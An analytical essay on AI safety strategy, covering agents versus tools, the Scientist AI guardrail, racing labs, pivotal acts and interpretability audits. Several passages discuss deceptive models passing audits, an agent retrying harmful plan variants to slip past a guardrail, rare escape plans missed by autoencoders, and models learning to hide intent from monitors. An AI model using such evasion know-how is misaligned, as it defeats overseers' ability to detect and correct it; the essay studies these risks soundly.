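A truthful oracle would also admit when it did not know the answer. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions, to measure whether models do this. Artificial Analysis (2025) explains that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones give companies a reason to build models that attempt every question. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one has no penalty, a model should guess even when it is only 5% sure. Deducting a point for each wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% sure.

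Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, the firm reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late October, it measured a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The firm revised its questions in October, so the rise from 51% to 59% does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

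A model with a high guessing rate can still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. In an invented example, a model with Astra's rate answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and about 24 wrongly, so about 72% of its answers are right. A model with Argon's rate that answers only 40 correctly gets two or three wrong, so about 94% of its answers are right, but it leaves many more questions unanswered. An oracle's owners might reasonably prefer either model.

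Rankings influence which of these models companies build. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of its overall index in October in which correct answers on this test count for 10% of the total and not guessing counts for 5%. A company therefore gets more credit for adding facts to a model than for teaching it to admit ignorance.

Argon's 4% shows that developers can largely get rid of guessing. It doesn't show that Argon is calibrated, since a model can decline to guess and still put the wrong probability on a forecast. The test also relies on questions with known answers, but people would most want an oracle for questions that nobody can answer yet, whose answers developers can't yet check.

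### Owners who want more than answers

Karnofsky had considered the possibility that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would already be ignoring common sense about safety and would be unlikely to use a theory of friendly goals, so the right response would be security measures to stop them. Yudkowsky also disagreed with Karnofsky about ordinary software, arguing that much of it acts without human approval. Cars apply stability control without the driver's permission, and factory robots carry out movements rather than just suggesting them. He thought people overlook such software because they mostly notice the programs that talk to them.

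Branwen's essay gave two reasons to expect tools to become agents. One is that people want results, such as arriving somewhere without having to drive, and good advice is a poor substitute. A person who has to approve every step also slows everything down. If human decisions take up a share h of the time a job needs, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

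When people account for half the time a job takes, an AI that is 100 times faster makes the job only 1.98 times faster, and no AI could make it more than twice as fast. The better the AI gets, the more its owners gain by removing the person. Human checking may also stop being useful. In chess contests between teams of people and computers, the people at first improved on the machine's moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

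Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always choose to only answer, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This prediction was only partly right for language models, which got most of their knowledge from pretraining on a fixed collection of text, without taking actions. Reinforcement learning and access to tools became important later, when companies wanted models to solve longer problems.

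The essay *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the most efficient plan to reach a goal, the AI may be the most powerful resource available, so the best plan may be to let the AI pursue the goal directly.

The real transition took about six years. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 only continued text that users gave it, though within weeks people had connected it to a computer's command line to see if it could work by itself. Developers then used human feedback to turn text predictors into chat assistants, and gave the assistants access to search engines and other services. Later they trained the assistants to work through long tasks alone. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised the company's newest models for professional work, coding and operating a computer.

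*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial explanation as Branwen. It adds that developers may not be able to avoid the change, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

Karnofsky was right that suggesting can be separated from acting. Developers can run the same model as a chatbot or as an agent, and can make it ask permission before each step. But he expected agents to come from somebody's shortsighted grab for power, whereas companies mostly built them because customers wanted to get work done. His own essay describes how a careful owner might begin to turn a tool into an agent. The tool could propose what data to collect, and its owners could let it skip human review of a step once experience showed that the review was unnecessary. An owner who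 makes enough of these decisions will have an agent, though each decision may be sensible.

### A plan for a machine that only explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers might build something close to an oracle. Yoshua Bengio helped pioneer the neural networks behind today's AI. The proposed system, Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts give their conclusions as probabilities.

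The training method is meant to keep goals out of the system. A language model learns to imitate what people write, including their attempts to mislead, while Scientist AI would learn to explain why they wrote it. Given the sentence "I have nothing to hide", for example, it would estimate how likely it is that the writer was honest, mistaken or lying. Training would never reward it for changing anything in the world. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability of each answer given the question and the context. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make Scientist AI more accurate and safer, but to make agents more dangerous.

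To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, but nobody would have to hide real answers, because the system would work out the imaginary case from its theories. Its answers would be only as accurate as those theories, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's automatic checker compares each hidden answer with what actually happened. A forecast for a world without the system can also be wrong in a world where people read it.

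The plan also relies on assumptions. Its safety argument is strongest for the perfect solution to the training problem, but real developers have to stop training before they reach it. An imperfect version could give nearly correct probabilities on its training data and badly wrong ones about a new kind of AI. Bengio and colleagues propose methods for coping with limited training and for preventing goals from emerging by accident, and the plan's success depends largely on how well these methods work in large systems. They also expect the system's theories to be understandable, as human scientific theories usually are. If that is wrong, people will again have answers they cannot check, as in the problem of the guarded diamond.

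Bengio and colleagues hope developers and governments will choose the safer path, but they do not assume that owners will be content with answers, so they also offer Scientist AI as a guardrail for those who build agents anyway. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was above a limit set by people. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the system. The leading companies were still building and selling more capable agents at the end of 2026, so the guardrail is the use that fits the market best.

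Use as a guardrail is also demanding. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries a thousand different versions of a harmful plan has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Developers would also find it hard to learn from the guardrail's false alarms, because when it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm.

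## When work towards a safe technology speeds up a dangerous one, 2012 to 2026

Bengio's plan tries to keep human goals out of the machine, but an older proposal, whole brain emulation, would deliberately copy them from a person. Researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. If somebody handed us a finished copy, it would look safer than an AI built from scratch, because it would have the scanned person's motives, and people have a lot of practice judging one another's motives.

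### Copying a brain

In a 2012 workshop report, Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the institute later renamed MIRI, described a problem with working towards whole brain emulation. Long before anyone could copy a whole brain, the research would reveal some of the methods brains use to learn and reason. Engineers could use those methods to build neuromorphic AI, which works partly like a brain but does not have any particular person's character.

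Bostrom developed the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled when developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, either because the other is needed first or because it is an obvious next step. Brain emulation might require only good scanners, fast computers and accurate models of small parts of the brain, without a theory of how thinking works. But the effort would also produce a lot of data on how those parts fit together, and Bostrom saw a good chance that someone would use it to build neuromorphic AI before emulation succeeded, which he thought might be an especially unsafe kind of AI.

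Even if emulation succeeded, the emulated people would probably go on to build AI, which carries its own risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building AI directly carries a 30% risk of disaster. Emulation carries a 5% risk, and the emulated people then build AI more carefully, at a risk of 20%. The total is 24%, so emulation is an improvement if we assume the programme achieves it. But the programme might produce neuromorphic AI first. If that carries a 40% risk, the programme is safer than building AI directly only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of reaching emulation first.

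The worry that progress in neuroscience could speed up dangerous brain-like AI remains untested. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Meanwhile, companies built powerful AI from text and computing power, with little help from brain scans. But the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects is close to what Salamon and Muehlhauser feared, so faster progress in neuroscience could still bring it closer.

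### Choosing which technology comes first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Under this principle, vaccines should come before biological weapons, for example. He doubted that governments could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive. Coupling limits this principle because speeding up a beneficial technology also speeds up any dangerous one coupled to it.

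It is also hard to tell which technologies are good. Michael Nielsen (2024) writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that he asked people about examples and got conflicting answers. Some said brain–computer interfaces were obviously defensive because they would help people keep up with AI. Others said they were obviously offensive because a company or government could use them to control people. Analysts also disagreed about whether Reagan's missile shield was defensive or offensive. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

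Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, partly because it could help defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people today would classify it that way, and wonders how much the classification depends on which danger people are discussing at the time. He recommends that independent evaluators keep reassessing whether a line of work reduces risk.

In some cases, markets are good at making technology safer. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Markets do this badly when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on someone other than the customer. Garfinkel's "unhappy valley", where customers cannot see an AI's faults, is one example.

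### Training with human feedback

Human-feedback training began as alignment research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network learned to give each clip a score r, under the assumption that:

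P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two clips have equal scores, the formula predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices, and the robot then learns to earn high scores. With about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot learned to do a backflip. One of Garfinkel's examples, the gripper that only appeared to hold an object, came from the same research.

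OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). Raters preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

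Alignment researchers could welcome this result because it gave companies a commercial reason to care about their work. It also showed every company how to turn a model it already had into a much better product. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months later. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI.

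Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He had regarded human feedback as the simplest approach to alignment that might work, and as a basis for more ambitious methods in which AI helps people judge answers they could not judge alone. He thought it had little effect on the speed of AI progress, because training on good examples alone worked nearly as well and other people would have adopted human feedback anyway as models improved. He also argued that holding it back would have created an overhang, in which models are more capable than people realise. Progress would then have been slower for a while and more abrupt later, when somebody found out what the models could do.

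Critics replied that he was measuring the wrong thing, because a technique can contribute little to a model's underlying ability and still turn that model into the product that starts a race. They argued that the harm came from the money and attention that followed ChatGPT, and that Google would have responded more slowly to a text predictor that rambled and insulted its users. The overhang argument is also uncomfortably general, since someone could use it to defend releasing almost any new capability early.

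A lot depends on how soon others would have done the same. By the autumn of 2022 DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, and Anthropic had an early, unreleased version of Claude. These examples support Christiano less than they seem to, because they show only that other safety researchers would have built such a chatbot. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on the method at OpenAI, and safety was a main purpose of Sparrow. Google's FLAN, a 2021 model, is more independent evidence. Its developers made it better at following instructions by fine-tuning it on examples, without human ratings. A delay of months therefore seems more likely than one of many years.

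Such a delay would have postponed dangerous AI by less time than the delay itself lasted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI research doubles its speed once a popular chatbot attracts investors, and that human feedback made this happen six months earlier. In those six months, researchers did as much work as they would have done in a year at the old speed. The extra work would have taken three months at the new speed, so dangerous AI arrives three months sooner. People also get three more months between the first popular chatbot and dangerous AI, in which they can study such systems and argue about regulation. Christiano's critics and defenders can each point to one of these effects, and which matters more depends on how well people use the time.

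The method can also do harm by helping people who don't share its inventors' aims, because training that makes a model obey its owner works for any owner. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that developers can easily use techniques for making models safe to make less safe ones. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents.

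### Laboratories founded for safety

Concern about safety also led people to found AI companies. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would control advanced AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before it did. Amodei led research at OpenAI while it developed GPT-3, then left with colleagues who wanted more emphasis on safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. By the end of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to build the strongest models.

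In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for building frontier AI. He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, and that the danger depends on how they do it. A company at the frontier can publish safety methods for others to adopt, show that responsible practices are compatible with profit, and compete for staff who care about them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

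Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic's example influences other companies, but he doesn't think this justifies the acceleration. He argues that the example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still influence the others.

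On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The signatories include Judea Pearl, Nate Soares and several people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center's announcement added that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the share offering raised more than $81 billion, the most in history.

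The weakened commitments are awkward for Amodei, because a company that leads by example needs to keep its promises under competition. There is also evidence that Anthropic speeds up AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

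This evidence doesn't show whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. Its researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and done similar work there, and its investors might have backed someone more careless. Gan's figure for safety knowledge gives a rough idea of what the company would have to achieve. If a year of accumulated knowledge reduces the danger by 64%, then three months of it reduces the danger by about 23%. A company that brings dangerous AI forward by three months loses that reduction, and would have to make up for it by reducing the danger at least as much through its own methods and its influence on rivals.

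Amodei's defence also relies on a claim about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach developers a great deal, so extra time is now worth having. If he is right, some of the earlier acceleration did less harm than the same acceleration would do today. But somebody had to build the stronger models before anyone could learn from them, and Nielsen notes that companies use this as a reason to build them. He agrees that building them helps companies align their own models, but thinks it also leads to powerful unaligned models elsewhere.

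### What rivals do when they hear the plan

An aligned AI would not by itself stop a careless company from building a dangerous one. Some alignment researchers therefore imagined that the first group with an aligned superintelligence would use it for a "pivotal act", a single action that prevented everyone else from building another. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* was destroying the world's graphics chips. He offered it to illustrate the power required, not as a plan he favoured.

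The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a laboratory with such a plan does harm long before it has the AI. Other developers who learn that the laboratory intends to shut them down by force have reason to hide their work, hurry, and refuse to cooperate on safety rules. The laboratory's own employees have to trust colleagues who are preparing to use enormous power without anyone's consent. Critch preferred to spread the task among many institutions, for example by using early AI to show governments the danger, which they could then regulate openly.

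Defenders of decisive acts can reply that governments may be too slow, and that a widely shared plan fails if one company ignores it. These are fair worries about Critch's alternative, but they don't remove the distrust. A thought experiment that starts with an aligned superintelligence compares the act with doing nothing from that moment on, so it leaves out the earlier years in which rivals respond to the intention to act.

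In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that if a government tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop it. The government could use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it, which might kill everyone. Rivals could spy on the project, then corrupt its training runs, cut power to its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

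Solving alignment would remove only the second reason. Suppose a rival counts extinction as a loss of 100 and domination as a loss of 60. It is certain the project will build a superintelligence, but sees a 50% chance that the project will lose control of it. The rival's expected loss is 80. A perfect alignment method lowers this to 60, so the rival would still accept considerable danger to stop the project. The method might even make matters worse, if it persuaded a cautious government to begin a project it had considered too risky.

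Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will deter such bids, as the threat of retaliation deterred nuclear attack. But progress towards superintelligence may be harder to recognise than a missile launch, since it could consist of better algorithms inside ordinary data centres. A government could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The standoff would be more stable if each side could inspect the other's data centres and knew what the other would treat as a reason to attack.

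### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present a broader argument that safety work can backfire, and treat it as a puzzle for anyone who finds its conclusion repugnant. A rock climber is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Their argument about AI has four premises:

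- A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be at the first failure, the worse we expect things to go.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at the first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
- We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

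An optimist can reject the first premise if safety improves fast enough. If the chance of a serious failure stays at 10% a year, failure is practically certain in the end, but if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because it depends on fallible people and institutions, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no precision. For example, if the yearly chance can never fall below 1%, a failure will still come eventually. Using AI to improve safety might keep safety and danger in balance for a time, but the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period would be enough for a serious failure.

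Another reply is to reduce the harm, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI is about to release. They also concede that handles on the cliff could be a good idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell. But they think damage from a very powerful AI would be hard to contain and sometimes impossible to undo, and that measures to limit it might also postpone the failure.

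A third group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist is going to blow up a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack worse, since the town is bigger, but it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but doubt that an AI catastrophe is certain whatever we do. They add that saving people along the way could bring the catastrophe closer, because AI that seems safe attracts funding. They are also sceptical that people would learn enough from one failure to prevent the next, though they admit they have no conclusive argument against it.

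The third premise is weaker than they suggest, because safety measures affect small failures differently. Human-feedback training fits the premise fairly well, since it made models pleasant enough to sell and helped to pay for stronger ones. The security tests of 2026 do not fit it, because they exposed dangerous behaviour early, while the damage was small, like a fall from four feet in the climber example. The argument therefore supports tests that make weak systems fail visibly, and counts against measures that only make them look reliable.

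The premise also assumes that AI keeps getting more powerful while safety work postpones the failure. If developers slow down, AI will be less powerful when the failure comes, and the failure will do less harm.

### A delay of six weeks

According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei announced at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

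The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a model of how AI research speeds itself up. The group's researchers and others have used the model to estimate what various measures would achieve.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
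| Waiting 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | A self-sustaining acceleration of AI research | About a year |

The two waiting periods come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the limit on computing power comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The estimates assume that a measure applies to every new model or continues for a long time, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and only the last measure would add close to that much time.

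Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the figure of 2–3 days as a median and thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods and soon make up most of the lost time. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research itself as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The six weeks could still be valuable if the next model's weights become harder to steal in that time, because a thief would gain months of Anthropic's progress at once.

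## Supposing full interpretability, 2019 to 2026

A delay like Anthropic's does little good unless developers use the time to find out whether their next model is safe. The most direct way would be to examine its internal workings. Interpretability researchers have worked towards this for years, and two well-known arguments describe what developers could do if that work succeeded completely.

### Inspecting an AI and changing its goal

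*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, describes the hopes of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah ranked auditing highest. Before releasing an AI, developers would examine it with every tool they had, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and train another. Olah's team measured its progress with a game in which one researcher secretly altered an image classifier and another had to work out the change by examining the network, without looking at its mistakes. For example, the altered classifier might label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

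Olah believed that researchers could in principle translate a whole network into code that people can understand, though the code might be as long as the core of an operating system. He also expected stronger networks to be easier to read, up to a point. On his theory, weak networks lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use muddled ones. Stronger networks learn clearer concepts, but above about human level those concepts become alien to us while staying clear.

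John Wentworth went further in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). With good enough tools, he argued, developers could simply change an AI's goal. A capable AI probably has its own concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. It may also contain a general search process that takes a goal and looks for a plan, much as a navigation program accepts any destination. Developers would find both and make the concept the search's goal, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search".

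Retargeting would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the network's own goal directly. Wentworth acknowledged that developers would still have to choose the right goal. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming.

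One critic doubted that networks contain a search of this kind, because a network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Most of its skill must therefore lie in generating a few good plans, and that skill may be specific to its old goal. Another commenter argued that if the chess program Stockfish were set to have as many pawns as possible, its ability to recognize winning positions would be of little use. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts work for any goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the exit is a helpful guide wherever the exit is.

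Both arguments depend on more than a good view of the network. An audit that finds nothing shows that an AI is safe only if the auditors can see everything that matters. Suppose an audit catches 90% of deceptive models and passes every honest one. If one model in ten is deceptive, only about 1% of the models that pass are deceptive. But if nine in ten are deceptive, developers who keep training new models until one passes will end up with a deceptive one 47% of the time. Retargeting likewise requires developers to find every process that pursues the old goal.

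Both arguments also assume that the network's concepts match ours. If its concept of "what the user intends" means "what the user will approve of", retargeting produces a model that seeks the user's approval rather than doing what the user intends.

Finally, both assume the reading stays accurate when people act on it. Hubinger limited the case for auditing to AIs that are not actively trying to deceive the tools. Olah also hoped to use interpretability during training, to reward a model for good reasoning as well as correct answers. He and his co-authors had warned that this might teach the model to fool them. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against a reading of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

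### How the tools work

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, which computes a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Researchers collect texts that have some property, such as requests for help with a crime, and texts that lack it. They then adjust w and b until the first group scores high and the second low. Probes take little compute, but researchers can build one only for a property they have thought of and can find examples of. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe detects a correlation, which the model may not use.

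A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder describes the activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It computes the features f from the activations x, then uses them to rebuild the activations as x̂:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise:

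‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and guess what it represents. One feature might respond to question marks and another to mentions of a particular city.

Attribution graphs trace how features lead to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, describes a method that replaces parts of a language model with a more readable component trained to imitate them. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. A companion paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, includes a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which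 helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

That experiment is good evidence that the graph captured a real step in the model's reasoning. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

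### What a partial reading can miss

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognising when a user wants to do harm. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. Some of these contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others looked dangerous but asked for something harmless, such as synonyms for the words in a threatening text.

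Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected them to do best there, because clear concepts should carry over better than accidental patterns. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the probe scored the harmful one higher 99.9% of the time. The best single feature could not fully separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

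The autoencoder also helped reveal that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed this flaw and similar ones before the comparison, which helped the probe too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also spot such flaws. They had earlier thought autoencoders promising for several tasks, but the advantage disappeared when they compared autoencoders with stronger alternatives. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative".

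Another DeepMind measurement shows how a partial tool can create false confidence. The team trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, to see what information had been lost. The probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.0018 on new prompts of a familiar kind. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048, about 27 times as much. Anyone who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the autoencoder had lost almost nothing.

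In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what a perfect tool would find. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

A high score can hide so many omissions because common features dominate it. A feature that adds an amount a to the activations in a share p of texts contributes this much variation:

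a² × p × (1 − p)

With a = 1, a feature active in half of all texts contributes 0.25, while one active in one text out of 10,000 contributes about 0.0001. An autoencoder therefore loses about 2,500 times less by leaving out the rare feature than by leaving out the common one. A plan that a model considers only when it sees a real chance to escape would be rare in this sense.

Measuring how much of a model's performance a tool explains has a similar weakness. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* notes that existing work leaves much of this performance unexplained. If a tool explains 90% of a strong model's score on a test, and a much weaker model also achieves 90% of that score, the explanation may cover only what the weaker model can do and leave out whatever makes the strong one dangerous.

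For these reasons, 90% of full interpretability might provide far less than 90% of the safety. A tiny share of the full picture could also be enough for a particular job. DeepMind's probe, for example, detects harmful requests extremely well but explains almost nothing about how the model works. Safety depends on whether a tool reveals the right thing, and an overall percentage is a poor guide to that.

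Overestimating a tool can be worse than not having it. In the audit example, where one model in ten is deceptive, suppose the developers believe the audit catches 90% of deceptive models. They think a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being deceptive, so they release it. If the audit actually catches only 30%, because most deception lies in the part of the model it cannot read, the chance is about 7%. Without the audit, they might have kept the model under tight restrictions.

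### Does interpretability speed up AI?

Hubinger also asked whether Olah's research would make AI more capable, and reported that Olah thought it probably would. If engineers who understand networks can design better ones than automated trial and error produces, AI will advance faster, but people will also know more about what they are building. If understanding brings no such advantage, the research will have neither effect, but auditing can still be useful. Olah bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm, accepting the technology coupling that Bostrom described for brain emulation.

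Published interpretability research has helped researchers design a model at least once. Anthropic researchers had described induction heads, parts of a network that continue patterns seen earlier in a text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on this work to find out why a kind of language model that needs less computation performed worse than the standard kind, and then designed a better version. Such findings can therefore help people build stronger models, but this example doesn't show how much sooner those models arrived.

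The startup Goodfire wants to use interpretability to steer training, which it calls intentional design. Its essay compares current training to steering a bus using a fogged-up rear-view mirror. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. OpenAI therefore thinks this research may be valuable, but it could want better control over its models, better performance or both, so its interest doesn't settle the dispute.

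The disappointing results with sparse autoencoders are some evidence against the worry that interpretability advances capabilities. A tool that does worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests is unlikely to have helped engineers much in designing networks. If interpretability improves enough to make Olah's audits reliable, the worry will become stronger, especially if companies use the same understanding to choose what their models learn.

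### From full understanding to useful signals

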